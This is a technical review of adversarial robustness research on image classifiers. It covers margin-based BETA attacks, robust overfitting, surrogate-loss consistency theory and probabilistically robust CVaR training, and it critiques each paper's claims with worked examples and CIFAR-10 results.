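Suppose a classifier has ten classes and an attacker can choose between two perturbations. The first gives the true class a probability of 0.11 and no other class more than 0.10. The cross-entropy loss is −ln 0.11 = 2.21, and the prediction is correct. The second gives the true class 0.49 and one wrong class 0.51. The loss is 0.71, but the prediction is wrong. An attacker who maximizes this loss picks the first perturbation and concludes that the classifier withstood the attack.

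This example compares two sets of probabilities without showing that a classifier would produce them. An appendix to the paper gives a classifier that behaves similarly. It takes two inputs and assigns three classes the scores −x₂, −x₁ and x₁. At x = (0, −1) the scores are 1, 0 and 0, and the first class is correct. With ℓ2 perturbations of length up to 0.8, the highest cross-entropy is 0.97, at δ = (0, 0.8). The scores there are 0.2, 0 and 0, so the prediction is still correct. The perturbation (0.57, 0.57) has a lower cross-entropy, 0.92, but the scores become 0.43, −0.57 and 0.57, so the classifier wrongly predicts the third class. Even a perfect search for the highest cross-entropy would miss this error.

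### Separate objectives for attacker and defender

To repair the attack, Robey and colleagues use the margin by which a wrong class beats the true one. Let f(x) be the vector of raw scores. For each wrong class j, define

M_j(δ) = f_j(x + δ) − f_y(x + δ)

The attacker looks for the wrong class and the perturbation that together give the largest margin. This is equivalent to maximizing the error itself, and the proof has two cases. If the largest margin is positive, some wrong class outscores the true one, so the perturbation causes an error and no perturbation can do more. If the largest margin is negative, the true class wins at every point of Δ. Then no perturbation causes an error, and all of them are equally good for the attacker. (If it is exactly zero, the outcome depends on how the classifier breaks ties.)

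Unlike the error, the margin has a useful gradient. The defender still minimizes cross-entropy, so the training problem becomes

minimize over θ: E[ ℓ(f(x + δ*), y) ], where δ* attains the largest M_j(δ) over all wrong classes j and all δ in Δ

This is a bilevel problem, meaning that one optimization problem depends on the solution of another. It is also a non-zero-sum game, because the attacker no longer maximizes the quantity that the defender minimizes.

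### When do the two attacks differ?

Cross-entropy can be written in terms of the margins:

ℓ(f(x + δ), y) = ln(1 + Σ exp(M_j(δ))), with the sum over all wrong classes j

The sum explains the ten-class example. Nine margins slightly below zero add up to more than one margin slightly above it.

With two classes there is only one margin, and the loss rises whenever that margin rises, so both attacks produce the same perturbation. Awasthi, Frank and colleagues use the same fact in *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses* (2021) for every loss that never increases as the true class's score rises relative to the other class's. The critique therefore applies only when there are at least three classes.

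With K classes, the loss on a correct prediction is at most ln K, because the true class has the highest probability, which is at least 1/K. Robey and colleagues write that the maximum loss can be arbitrarily large without an error, but this requires the number of classes to grow. On CIFAR-10, a loss above ln 10 = 2.30 always means an error. If the maximum loss is below ln 2 = 0.69, the true class always has more than half the probability, so no perturbation in Δ causes an error. An attack that exactly maximizes the loss can therefore miss an error only when the maximum is between 0.69 and 2.30. For the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the upper limit is 6.9.

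The paper's conclusion about training is too strong. Its abstract states that the usual surrogate "voids all guarantees" on the robustness of trained classifiers. But if the rescaled loss is at least as large as the error at every perturbation, its maximum is at least as large as the maximum error. Standard adversarial training therefore still minimizes an upper bound on the robust error, provided the attack finds the true maximum.

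The new formulation gives a tighter bound on the robust error. In the ten-class example, the robust error is 1, the standard bound is 2.21/0.693 = 3.2, and the new bound is 0.71/0.693 = 1.03. The difference may matter in practice, because training with the looser bound uses a perturbation that the network already classifies correctly.

### BETA and BETA-AT

The attack that follows from this formulation is BETA, for "best targeted attack". For each image it takes these steps.

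1. Start from a separate random perturbation δ_j for every wrong class j.
2. Move each δ_j by a gradient step that raises M_j, using a standard optimizer such as RMSprop.
3. Project each δ_j back into Δ, and keep the pixel values in their valid range.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.
5. Return the perturbation with the largest margin.

BETA-AT, the matching training method, runs BETA on each training image, then takes a gradient step on the weights to lower the cross-entropy at the perturbed image.

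BETA runs one search per wrong class, so ten steps on CIFAR-10 require 90 gradients per image, compared with 10 for PGD. With 100 classes, ten steps would require 990. Robey and colleagues acknowledge that BETA-AT requires significantly more computation than PGD training or TRADES.

The equivalence with the error-maximizing attack also holds only if BETA finds the largest margin. Like the loss, the margin can have many local maxima, so the search can stop at one that isn't the largest.

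BETA-AT's weight update also poses a difficulty because it treats the perturbation as fixed. Danskin's theorem justifies this in the ordinary min-max problem by showing that, when the weights change slightly, the maximum loss changes, to first order, as if the worst perturbation had stayed the same. The theorem doesn't apply when the attacker maximizes a margin and the defender minimizes cross-entropy. A small shift in the attacker's perturbation δ* can then change the cross-entropy to first order, and the update ignores this effect.

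An appendix proposes a smoother variant that trains on the perturbations for all wrong classes, with weights proportional to exp(μM_j), where M_j is the margin for class j. The smoothed margin used to justify this, (1/μ) ln Σ exp(μM_j), is an upper bound on the largest margin, but the paper treats it as a lower bound. For nine equal margins and μ = 1, it exceeds the largest margin by 2.2, so a positive value doesn't imply an error.

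### How strong is the attack?

Robey and colleagues ran BETA with 30 steps and one start on nine leading CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench. Robust accuracies were 0.03 to 0.17 percentage points higher than with AutoAttack, so BETA found 3 to 17 fewer errors among 10,000 images, but it was about five times as fast on average.

The same comparison includes APGD-T, the part of AutoAttack that targets one wrong class at a time. With the same number of steps and starts, APGD-T matched BETA on one model and found slightly more errors on the other eight. The results support targeting individual classes, which researchers were already doing. Robey and colleagues credit Sven Gowal and co-authors with observing in 2019 that multi-targeted attacks estimate robustness more accurately, and describe their own additions as a proof that covers nonlinear networks and the use of such an attack in training.

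Margins have another advantage, unrelated to the choice between upper and lower bounds. The gradient of the cross-entropy is the sum of the margins' gradients, each multiplied by the probability the network gives to that margin's wrong class. When the network is almost certain of the true class, these probabilities are close to zero and PGD stalls. The gradient of a margin doesn't shrink in this way, which helps even with two classes, where both objectives have the same maximizer.

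In the paper's training experiments, BETA was sometimes weaker than PGD. On the last checkpoint of a PGD-trained network, accuracy was 39.9% under ten steps of PGD, 39.5% under forty steps of PGD, and 40.2% under ten steps of BETA. BETA was the strongest of the three attacks on the network's most robust checkpoint, where the accuracies were 46.7%, 45.9% and 43.6%. An attack that always found the largest margin would never leave accuracy higher than another attack did, so BETA must have missed the largest margin on some images.

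### Robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that long adversarial training can make a network less robust on new data. In ordinary deep learning, long training seldom hurts performance on new data. On CIFAR-10, test accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack peaked at 56.8%, shortly after the first reduction of the learning rate, and ended at 48.6%, while accuracy on attacked training images kept improving. They called this robust overfitting and observed it on four datasets, including ImageNet, where robust accuracy fell from 37.3% to 14.5% with ε = 4/255.

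The simplest remedy is early stopping, which means keeping the checkpoint that performs best on held-out images. It can change how methods compare. The TRADES paper had reported 56.6% robust accuracy, apparently a clear improvement on PGD training, but plain PGD training with early stopping reached 56.8%. When Rice and colleagues trained TRADES to the end, its robust accuracy fell to 49.4%. They also tried smoother learning-rate schedules, penalties on large weights and several kinds of data augmentation. None of these alone did better than early stopping except semi-supervised learning, which adds unlabelled images and gave better results at some checkpoints.

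Robey and colleagues attribute robust overfitting to the attacker's surrogate loss. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with the usual ε of 8/255 and compared the best checkpoint with the last. The table shows accuracies in percent. PGD-10 is a ten-step attack, and APGD is PGD with an adaptive step size.

| Training method | Clean, best | PGD-10, best | PGD-10, last | APGD, best | APGD, last |
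|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 83.7 | 46.7 | 39.9 | 44.4 | 42.6 |
| TRADES, 10 steps | 81.6 | 47.9 | 42.3 | 43.3 | 41.3 |
| MART, 10 steps | 78.8 | 49.1 | 41.1 | 45.0 | 42.9 |
| BETA-AT, 5 steps | 87.0 | 44.0 | 43.2 | 41.4 | 41.0 |
| BETA-AT, 10 steps | 85.4 | 45.7 | 45.4 | 44.3 | 44.1 |
| BETA-AT, 20 steps | 82.1 | 50.0 | 48.7 | 45.3 | 45.3 |

Under PGD-10, the PGD-trained network loses 6.8 points between its best and last checkpoints, while the network trained with ten-step BETA-AT loses 0.3. Under APGD, the losses are 1.7 and 0.2 points. The APGD figures are hard to interpret because the last PGD-trained checkpoint scores higher under APGD than under PGD-10, supposedly the weaker attack.

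With early stopping, most of BETA-AT's advantage disappears. Under APGD, ten-step BETA-AT and PGD training have practically equal robust accuracy, although BETA-AT's clean accuracy is 1.7 points higher. Twenty-step BETA-AT has the highest robust accuracy in every column, but its lead over MART under APGD is 0.3 points, less than the standard error of a single accuracy measured on 10,000 images. It leads MART more clearly in clean accuracy, by 3.3 points, but needs 180 attack gradients per training image, compared with 10 for MART. A fairer test of the objective would give PGD training as much computation as BETA-AT.

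These results show that the choice of perturbations affects robust overfitting, at least for one architecture on one dataset. They don't establish that the mismatch between loss and error causes the overfitting. Rice and colleagues found that the loss on attacked test images rises along with the number of errors. If the mismatch were the whole explanation, that loss should keep falling. The network gets worse on new images even by the measure it was trained to minimize, so the explanation must include a failure to generalize.

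Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, propose one. Some features belong to several classes, such as the wheels that cars and trucks share. Wheels help a network tell a car from a bird or a frog, but they also raise the score for "truck". Standard training labels assign a probability of 1 to the true class and 0 to all others, so any probability the network gives to "truck" for an image of a car adds to the loss. Early in training, the shared features lower the loss. Once the loss is small, the network can reduce it further by replacing them with features that only cars have, which makes it easier to fool on new images.

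To test this, Wei and colleagues measured how much each feature contributes to each class's score on attacked images and compared these contributions between classes. In a 200-epoch run on CIFAR-10, the overlap between classes increased until epoch 108, when robust accuracy peaked, and was much lower by the end. The pattern also appeared with other datasets, architectures and norms. When a second network supplied softer labels, which leave some probability for similar classes, the overlap hardly changed between the best and last checkpoints, and robust overfitting was milder. The evidence is mostly correlational, though a simplified mathematical model supports the mechanism.

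This explanation attributes overfitting partly to the defender's loss, which BETA-AT leaves unchanged, so it doesn't explain why BETA-AT overfits so little. One possible reason is that perturbations with a lower cross-entropy make the network less likely to drop shared features, but neither paper tests this.

The problem remains open. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still describes robust overfitting as a "central failure mode" of adversarial training. It lists sharp loss landscapes and memorization of individual examples as likely causes, and early stopping and weight averaging as partial remedies. Other researchers have continued working on bilevel formulations. *A Doubly Stochastically Perturbed Algorithm for Linearly Constrained Bilevel Optimization* (2025) gives the attacker and learner separate objectives, and reports that bilevel methods generally did better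 than standard adversarial training and TRADES at ε = 8/255 and 16/255.

### Does minimizing the loss minimize the errors?

Even with a perfect attacker, the defender may minimize the loss without minimizing the error. Statisticians call a surrogate loss consistent if, for every data distribution, any sequence of functions that brings the average loss to its minimum also brings the error to its minimum.

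Most of the theory concerns two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. The classifier predicts +1 when its score f(x) is positive, and its loss is φ(y·f(x)) for some decreasing function φ. Cross-entropy corresponds to φ(z) = ln(1 + exp(−z)), the logistic loss. Without an adversary, a convex φ is consistent exactly when it has a negative slope at zero, so all the common choices are consistent.

Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues (2022) prove in *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* that no convex loss is consistent when an adversary can perturb the inputs. Frank and Niles-Weed (2023) give a counterexample only a few lines long in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*.

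1. Let both classes be equally common and have the same uniform distribution on a ball, and let ε equal the ball's diameter. The adversary can then move any example to any point of the ball.
2. Always giving the same answer has a robust error of 1/2, which is the best possible. For a convex φ, the lowest possible robust loss is φ(0), which the function f = 0 attains.
3. Now let f be 1/n at the centre of the ball and −1/n everywhere else. The adversary can always reach a point with the wrong sign, so the robust error is 1.
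4. The robust loss is φ(−1/n), which approaches φ(0) as n grows.

For the logistic loss and n = 100, the robust loss is 0.698, just above the minimum of 0.693, but the classifier gets every example wrong under attack. This can happen because the loss is nearly the same for scores of +0.01 and −0.01, even though the prediction depends only on the sign.

BETA-AT doesn't solve this problem. With two classes, the margin attack and the loss attack choose the same perturbation, so BETA-AT has the same objective as standard adversarial training and fails on the same example. Robey and colleagues leave the consistency of their formulation to future work.

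Frank and Niles-Weed also determine exactly which losses are consistent under attack. The condition is that for some score z

½φ(z) + ½φ(−z) < φ(0)

When both labels are equally likely, a score that favors either label must have a lower average loss than a score of zero. No convex loss meets this condition, because the average of a convex function at z and −z is never below its value at 0. The ramp loss, which is 1 for scores up to zero, falls in a straight line to 0 at some positive score m, and stays there, does meet it. At z = m the average is 1/2, while φ(0) is 1. In the counterexample, the ramp loss stays at 1 for every n, twice its minimum, so the bad sequence no longer minimizes the loss.

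### How common is the failure?

The counterexample is unusual because its two classes are identical and the adversary can move any input anywhere. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (Frank, 2024) shows that, if the data have a density, a standard convex loss is consistent for a given distribution exactly when the best robust classifier is essentially unique. Two optimal classifiers count as essentially the same if every classifier that matches them wherever they agree is also optimal.

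For two equally likely one-dimensional Gaussian classes with means 1 and −1 and the same variance, this condition holds when ε is below 1. At larger ε, "always positive" and "always negative" are both optimal, but a rule between the two need not be, and convex losses can fail. If the classes are more than 2ε apart, convex losses that are consistent without an adversary remain consistent under attack. This result would apply to CIFAR-10 if its classes are as well separated as its sample images suggest. For some distributions, the ordinary Bayes classifier is unique but the adversarial one is not unique at any positive ε. Nobody has a general test for uniqueness in more than one dimension.

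*Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (Frank, 2025) adds rates to these results. Suppose one of the two labels has a probability of at least 90% at every input, even after the best possible attack. For the logistic loss, the robust error then exceeds its minimum by at most about 2.7 times the amount by which the robust loss exceeds its own minimum. For the ramp loss, the factor is 2, with no condition on the labels.

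These guarantees assume that training can produce any function. For restricted model classes, researchers often begin with calibration, which is consistency checked at one input at a time. The two properties are equivalent when there is no adversary and the functions are unrestricted. The equivalence fails with an adversary because the loss at one input then depends on the scores at all the points around it.

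Bao, Scott and Sugiyama (2020), in *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification*, proved that no convex loss is calibrated for linear classifiers under attack, and identified some nonconvex losses that are. They also claimed that calibration implies consistency. Awasthi and colleagues refuted this by proving that no continuous loss of the kind discussed here is consistent for linear classifiers on every distribution. Their proof flips labels at rates chosen so that the most robust linear classifier stays the same but the surrogate loss favours a very different one. Bao and colleagues withdrew the claim in a correction.

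In their correction, Bao and colleagues also compare two losses in a simulation with linear classifiers and a perturbation size of 0.1. Training with a convex hinge loss left 10.4% of the examples close enough to the decision boundary to be vulnerable, compared with 1.2% for a shifted ramp loss, but the hinge classifier made fewer errors on unaltered inputs. They add that convex losses can be calibrated if no input has nearly equal probabilities for the two labels. Dobriban and colleagues at Penn likewise prove that surrogate losses can be calibrated for linear classifiers in certain models, under conditions stronger than convexity.

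The negative results are broader for neural networks. Awasthi and colleagues prove that the worst-case convex losses used in adversarial training are not calibrated for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, and *A Finer Calibration Analysis for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) extends such results to a weaker definition of calibration. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) proves that, for most model classes used in practice, these losses give no useful general bound on the robust error. It does prove such bounds for the worst-case ramp loss when the model is linear or a network with one hidden layer. However, the ramp loss is flat wherever the prediction is wrong, so an example that the network misclassifies under attack produces no gradient to learn from.

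## What is gained and lost by asking for robustness to most perturbations?

Adversarial training pursues a strict target, under which one bad perturbation anywhere in Δ makes an input count as a failure. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, relax this target. They draw perturbations δ at random from Δ, usually with equal probability everywhere, and tolerate errors on a share ρ of them. A classifier fails at an input x with label y only if

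P[ the prediction at x + δ is not y ] > ρ

With ρ = 0.01, a test input passes if the classifier errs on 3 of every 1,000 random perturbations of it, and fails if the classifier errs on 20. ProbAcc(ρ) is the share of test inputs that pass.

Control engineers and operations researchers have long required designs to work with high probability rather than always, because a few rare events can dominate a worst-case design. Robey and colleagues cite evidence that adversarial examples lie in regions of small volume, and argue that adversarial training sacrifices too much accuracy to guard against them.

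### From a maximum to a quantile

In the semi-infinite formulation, the loss of every perturbation had to stay within a bound. Probabilistic robustness lets a share ρ of the perturbations exceed the bound, here called u:

minimize u subject to P[ ℓ(δ) ≤ u ] ≥ 1 − ρ

The solution is the (1 − ρ)-quantile of the loss, known in finance as the value at risk. Training minimizes the average of this quantile over the data. If the loss counts errors, the quantile is 1 when the classifier misclassifies more than a fraction ρ of the perturbations and 0 otherwise, which is the definition above. At ρ = 0, the quantile ignores only sets of perturbations with zero probability. Robey later applied the same quantile to environments instead of perturbations.

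Other ways to move between the average and the maximum already existed. An L^q norm raises each loss to the power q, averages the results and takes the q-th root. A tilted loss is (1/t) ln E[exp(tℓ)]. Both approach the maximum as q or t grows. Suppose we sample 100 perturbations, of which 98 have a loss of 0.1 and two have a loss of 5. The last column shows the results if those two losses are 50 instead.

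| Summary of the 100 losses | Two losses of 5 | Two losses of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.198 | 1.098 |
| L^q norm, q = 2 | 0.71 | 7.07 |
| L^q norm, q = 10 | 3.38 | 33.8 |
| Tilted loss, t = 1 | 1.40 | 46.1 |
| Quantile, ρ = 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| CVaR, ρ = 0.05 | 2.06 | 20.06 |
| Maximum | 5 | 50 |

The quantile doesn't change, because the two bad perturbations fit within the 5% tolerance. ρ is also easy to interpret as a share of perturbations, whereas no value of q or t corresponds to one. Robey and colleagues add that the L^q norm takes a lot of computation during training and that the gradients of the tilted loss become unstable for large t.

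They also state that, for a symmetric distribution of perturbations, the quantile at ρ = 1/2 equals the average loss. This is true if the loss is linear in δ, but not in general. If δ is uniform between −1 and 1 and the loss is δ², the average is 1/3 and the median is 1/4.

### Training with CVaR

The quantile is a poor training target. In the example, minimizing it does not reduce the losses on the two bad perturbations, yet the quantile would jump from 0.1 to 5 if there were six bad ones. Robey and colleagues therefore minimize the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss over the worst share ρ of the perturbations. Here the worst five losses are 5, 5, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, so the CVaR is 2.06. CVaR is never below the quantile, and no other convex upper bound is tighter. It equals the mean at ρ = 1 and approaches the maximum as ρ goes to 0, again leaving aside sets of zero probability.

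One can compute CVaR without sorting the losses:

CVaR = min over α of α + E[ max(ℓ(δ) − α, 0) ] / ρ

The best cutoff α is the quantile, which is 0.1 in the example, so the formula gives 0.1 + 0.02 × 4.9/0.05 = 2.06. Finding α is a convex problem in one variable, however complicated the network is, whereas PGD has to search a space of 3,072 dimensions with many local peaks.

For each batch of images, the algorithm works as follows.

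1. Draw M random perturbations of every image and compute their losses.
2. Count the losses that are at least α, call this number k, and replace α by α − η(1 − k/(ρM)).
3. Repeat steps 1 and 2 up to T times.
4. Update the network's weights by a gradient step on the average of max(ℓ − α, 0)/ρ, so that only perturbations above the cutoff count.

The cutoff α settles when k, the number of sampled losses above it, equals ρM. Robey and colleagues used M = 20 and a step size η of 1, and saw little benefit from repeating the update more than ten times. But 20 samples give little information about a 1% tail, since ρM is then only 0.2, less than one perturbation. If α starts below all 20 losses, the first step as printed raises it by 99, far above any realistic loss, and each later step lowers it by only 1. After ten steps, no loss exceeds the cutoff, so the weights receive no gradient.

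In the paper's appendix, Robey and colleagues report that they tried training values of ρ from 0.01 to 4 and that larger ones tended to give higher ProbAcc, possibly because training was unstable for small ones. A value above 1 makes no sense as a share of perturbations. With such a value, every step of the algorithm lowers α until all the losses lie above it. The weight update is then the ordinary average gradient over random perturbations, divided by ρ, which is data augmentation with random noise and a smaller learning rate. For the main results they chose ρ from this range by cross-validation, but the appendix lists only the candidates, not the values chosen. The published accuracies therefore don't show that concentrating on the tail of the loss is what helps.

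### Why the tradeoff disappears in high dimensions

Robey and colleagues' main theorem returns to two Gaussian classes with means μ and −μ, for which the best worst-case rule acts as if both means were ε closer to the origin. They let δ be uniform on the ℓ2 ball of radius ε. For ρ up to 1/2, the best linear rule then predicts "positive" when

(1 − v/‖μ‖) x·μ > q/2

where q again depends on the class shares. This is the worst-case rule with ε replaced by a smaller distance v. The decision boundary of a linear classifier cuts a cap off the ball around x, and the classifier errs on the perturbations in that cap. The cap contains exactly a share ρ of the ball's volume when the boundary is at distance v from x.

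In one dimension, the "ball" is an interval and v = (1 − 2ρ)ε, so ignoring 1% of the perturbations leaves an effective radius of 0.98ε. In d dimensions,

v ≈ ε·z/√d

where z is the value that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds with probability ρ. For ρ = 0.01, z is 2.33. With the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, the effective radius is about 0.04ε. Even if the classifier may err on only one perturbation in a billion, it is about 0.11ε. A random vector spreads its length over all the dimensions, so very little of it points towards the decision boundary.

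The gap between the lowest probabilistic error and the Bayes classifier's clean error therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√d for every ρ above 0, but doesn't shrink at ρ = 0. Robey and colleagues prove the same for linear regression. In the earlier regression example (ε = 0.5 and a noise variance of 0.25), the true coefficients have a worst-case error of 0.90, while their probabilistic error in 3,072 dimensions with ρ = 0.01 is about 0.27.

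With the settings of the earlier worked example for classification (20% positives, ‖μ‖ = 1 and ε = 0.5), the Bayes classifier has a clean error of 11.2%, and the best worst-case error is 18.6%. In 3,072 dimensions with ρ = 0.01, the best linear rule moves the threshold only from 0.693 to 0.708, and its probabilistic error is 11.5%. Nonlinear rules can't do much better, because no classifier's probabilistic error can be below 11.2% when ρ is below 1/2. Any classifier can be converted into one that gives each input the label most of its perturbations receive. The new classifier's clean error is at most the original's probabilistic error, and it can't be lower than the Bayes classifier's 11.2%.

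However, the unmodified Bayes classifier also has a probabilistic error of 11.5%. The tradeoff disappears in this model because random perturbations of a fixed length become almost harmless in high dimensions, so a classifier needs no special training to withstand them. Random perturbations from the ℓ∞ set used for images are similarly harmless, as the linear classifier with 3,072 weights in the first section showed.

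### How many examples does it take?

Robey and colleagues also claim an advantage in sample complexity, the number of examples needed to learn. For any ρ₀ below 1/2, they construct a class of classifiers for which worst-case learning needs a number of examples proportional to log₂(1/ρ₀). For the same class, learning with a tolerance between ρ₀ and 1 − ρ₀ needs no more examples than ordinary learning.

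The construction for ρ₀ = 0.01 uses eight inputs, far enough apart that their perturbation sets don't overlap, and 256 classifiers, one for each subset of the inputs. Each classifier answers 1 everywhere except in a tiny region near each input in its subset. Under worst-case robustness, each of these regions causes a failure, so the 256 classifiers produce all 256 patterns of failure, and the learner needs data to tell them apart. With a tolerance of 1%, the regions are too small to count as failures.

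But then all 256 classifiers have the same loss at every input, so there is nothing to learn. The result shows that the two sample complexities can differ, but the class was built only to show this. The paper's conclusion calls the sample complexity "exponentially lower", although the advantage grows only with the logarithm of 1/ρ₀. For a tolerance of one in a million, the construction needs 21 inputs instead of eight.

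*On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness* (Raman, Subedi and Tewari, 2022) shows that a similar construction can give the opposite result. It adds to each perturbation set a region of probability exactly ρ that every classifier gets wrong. This uses up the tolerance, so even a tiny further region of error causes a failure. For every ρ below 1, the paper obtains a class with VC dimension at most 1 that no proper algorithm can learn under probabilistic robustness. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way, and a value this low means the class is easy to learn in the ordinary sense. A proper algorithm must return a classifier from the class itself, as ordinary training of a network does. The perturbation sets are standard norm balls with uniform noise, so the difficulty doesn't come from an unusual adversary.

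The difficulty comes from the jump in the loss at ρ. Raman and colleagues prove that any class with a finite VC dimension is learnable if the loss changes gradually with the share of misclassified perturbations. One such loss is

min( share misclassified / ρ , 1 )

This loss is the CVaR of the error count. If the classifier gets 2% of the perturbations wrong and ρ is 5%, this loss is 0.4, whereas the quantile loss is 0. Training with CVaR therefore has a statistical benefit as well as a computational one, although the number of examples needed for the guarantee grows roughly as 1/ρ².

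Another way to avoid the difficulty is to train for a stricter tolerance ρ* and test at ρ. The learner's error at ρ is then close to the lowest error that any classifier in the class achieves at ρ*. The required number of examples is proportional to 1/(ρ − ρ*)², apart from logarithmic factors. For ρ = 0.05, the value of 1/(ρ − ρ*)² is 10,000 if ρ* = 0.04 and 400 if ρ* = 0.

Full worst-case training can replace the last case, ρ* = 0. Raman and colleagues prove that a classifier with the lowest worst-case error on enough training examples is also probabilistically robust, whatever the distribution of the noise. But its error is guaranteed only relative to the best *worst-case* error, which may be high. In the Gaussian example, the worst-case rule has a probabilistic error of 13.9%, which is below its worst-case error of 18.6%, as the theorem implies, but above the 11.5% that the Bayes classifier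 achieves without any robust training.

### Can a classifier be robust at a point it gets wrong?

Probabilistic robustness doesn't depend on how a classifier labels the unaltered input, which has zero probability under uniform noise. *It begins with a boundary* (Bungert, García Trillos and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a classifier whose decision region has a thin spike reaching one of two training points. The classifier mislabels that point, but the spike covers so little of the surrounding ball that the loss is zero.

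High dimensions make this worse. In 3,072 dimensions, shrinking a ball's radius by 0.15% leaves only 1% of its volume. At ρ = 0.01, a classifier could therefore be wrong at x and under every perturbation shorter than 0.998ε, and still count as robust at x. Almost all perturbations drawn uniformly from the ball have nearly the maximum length. Drawing the length of δ uniformly between 0 and ε would avoid this particular problem.

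Bungert and colleagues correct the definition by also counting an input as a failure if the classifier gets the unaltered input wrong. The new risk is the ordinary clean risk plus a penalty for correctly classified inputs with more than a share ρ of misclassified perturbations. Such inputs lie near the decision boundary, so the penalty acts as a measure of the boundary's length. The worst-case risk splits in the same way, with a penalty on every correctly classified input within ε of the boundary. (The correction doesn't address the problem of short perturbations, because the classifier only has to be right at x itself.)

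They also ask whether a best classifier exists. Suppose two training points from different classes have overlapping perturbation balls, and ρ is slightly smaller than the share of each ball that lies in the overlap. Giving the whole overlap to one class would make the other point fail, but dividing it about evenly between the classes gives zero loss. A checkerboard pattern does this, however small its squares. As the squares shrink, the classifiers approach a function that is one half everywhere in the overlap, which isn't a classifier because it doesn't choose a label. The usual existence proof needs such limits to be classifiers, so it fails here.

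Bungert and colleagues prove that a best classifier always exists for CVaR, with or without their correction. For the original quantile loss, they prove this only for "soft" classifiers, which may return any number between 0 and 1.

Their analysis also qualifies the claim that ρ interpolates between ordinary and adversarial training. As ρ goes to 0, the lowest CVaR risk approaches the lowest worst-case risk, under mild conditions that uniform noise satisfies. But the classifiers that achieve it need not approach a worst-case optimum, because a classifier can treat an isolated training point differently from everything around it without increasing its CVaR risk. This can't happen if the noise distribution also gives positive probability to nearby data points. At the other end, ρ = 1, the original CVaR risk equals the average error under noise, and no value of ρ turns it into the clean risk.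 The corrected risk does approach the clean risk if one lets ρ in min(share/ρ, 1) grow beyond 1.

### CIFAR-10 results

Robey and colleagues tested their method on ResNet-18 networks with uniform noise from the usual ℓ∞ set, ε = 8/255. All figures are percentages.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | ProbAcc(0.1) | ProbAcc(0.05) | ProbAcc(0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38 | 1.25 | 86.35 | 84.20 | 79.17 |
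| Random noise | 94.21 | 1.08 | 86.35 | 84.15 | 79.19 |
| PGD | 84.38 | 47.07 | 83.18 | 82.90 | 82.32 |
| DALE | 84.83 | 50.02 | 83.77 | 83.53 | 82.90 |
| Probabilistically robust | 93.82 | 0.71 | 91.45 | 90.63 | 88.55 |

The new method keeps almost all of the clean accuracy and has the highest ProbAcc at every tolerance. It leads the best baseline by 5.10 points at ρ = 0.1, 6.43 at 0.05 and 5.65 at 0.01, where the best baseline is DALE. The paper's text gives the lead at ρ = 0.01 as more than six points, which is true only at ρ = 0.05. The lead also shrinks from ρ = 0.05 to ρ = 0.01, although the paper says it keeps growing as the tolerance gets stricter.

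On SVHN, the method scores 91.74% at ρ = 0.01, compared with 89.92% for training with random noise. On MNIST, it leads PGD training by only 0.2 points.

The ordinary network's ProbAcc at ρ = 0.01 is 15 points below its clean accuracy, while the Bayes classifier in the Gaussian model lost 0.3 points. Random noise evidently matters more for deep networks than the theorem suggests, so training has room to improve their robustness to it.

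The weak result for random-noise training is suspicious. The network trained with uniform noise averaged 91.15% accuracy on images with such noise, slightly below the ordinary network's 91.31%. One would expect training on the same kind of noise used in testing to help, and a later benchmark found that it does.

### Random faults and deliberate attackers

For random disturbances, the results favour the probabilistic method. If a camera's noise resembles the test noise, the classifier should be judged by how often it fails on that noise. The probabilistically robust network passes the test on about six more images in every hundred than the PGD-trained one, and it makes far fewer mistakes on clean images. This advantage depends on knowing what the noise is like. Real faults, such as a dead row of pixels or a scratched lens, affect many pixels in the same way at once, so a test with independent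 noise gives little evidence of how the network would handle them.

The method offers almost no protection against a deliberate attacker. Under a PGD attack, the network's accuracy is 0.71%, lower than the ordinary network's 1.25%. An attacker looks for the 1% of perturbations that the definition ignores, and can find them by following the gradient for a few steps.

An attacker without access to gradients can keep trying random perturbations. If 1% of them fool the classifier, the chance of at least one success in n independent tries is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which passes one half at 69 tries. A tolerance of 1% is therefore reasonable for a fault that occurs once, but not for an attacker who can try again. Randomized smoothing converts accuracy under random noise into protection against worst-case changes, but the classifier must take a vote over many noisy copies of each input.

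Robey and colleagues report that lowering ρ in training raises accuracy under PGD but reduces clean accuracy, and they take this as evidence that their algorithm spans the range from average to worst case. Tests with stronger attacks cast doubt on this. In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a CIFAR-10 network with CVaR that scored 41.79% under ten-step PGD, 33.45% under twenty-step PGD and 0% under AutoAttack. The network had appeared robust because its gradients misled PGD, the problem that AutoAttack was designed to expose.

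### Does adversarial training already do the job?

*PRBench* compares 13 training methods on seven datasets, using 229 trained models. Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training improves probabilistic robustness "for free" and usually beats the methods designed for it. They suggest there may be little practical need for separate methods.

This conclusion depends on their leaving out every image that a model misclassifies without noise. They do so on the grounds that being consistently wrong isn't robustness, but the original ProbAcc already counts such an image as a failure, because it compares each prediction with the true label. Leaving these images out removes a model's clean errors from its score, which favours less accurate models. The table puts the errors back by multiplying each score by clean accuracy, for CIFAR-10 with ρ = 0.01 and uniform noise of up to 0.03 (about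 8/255).

| Training method | Clean accuracy (%) | ProbAcc, correct images only (%) | ProbAcc, all images (%) | AutoAttack accuracy (%) | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85 | 89.82 | 85.2 | 0.0 | 3 |
| Uniform noise | 94.17 | 94.90 | 89.4 | 0.0 | 3 |
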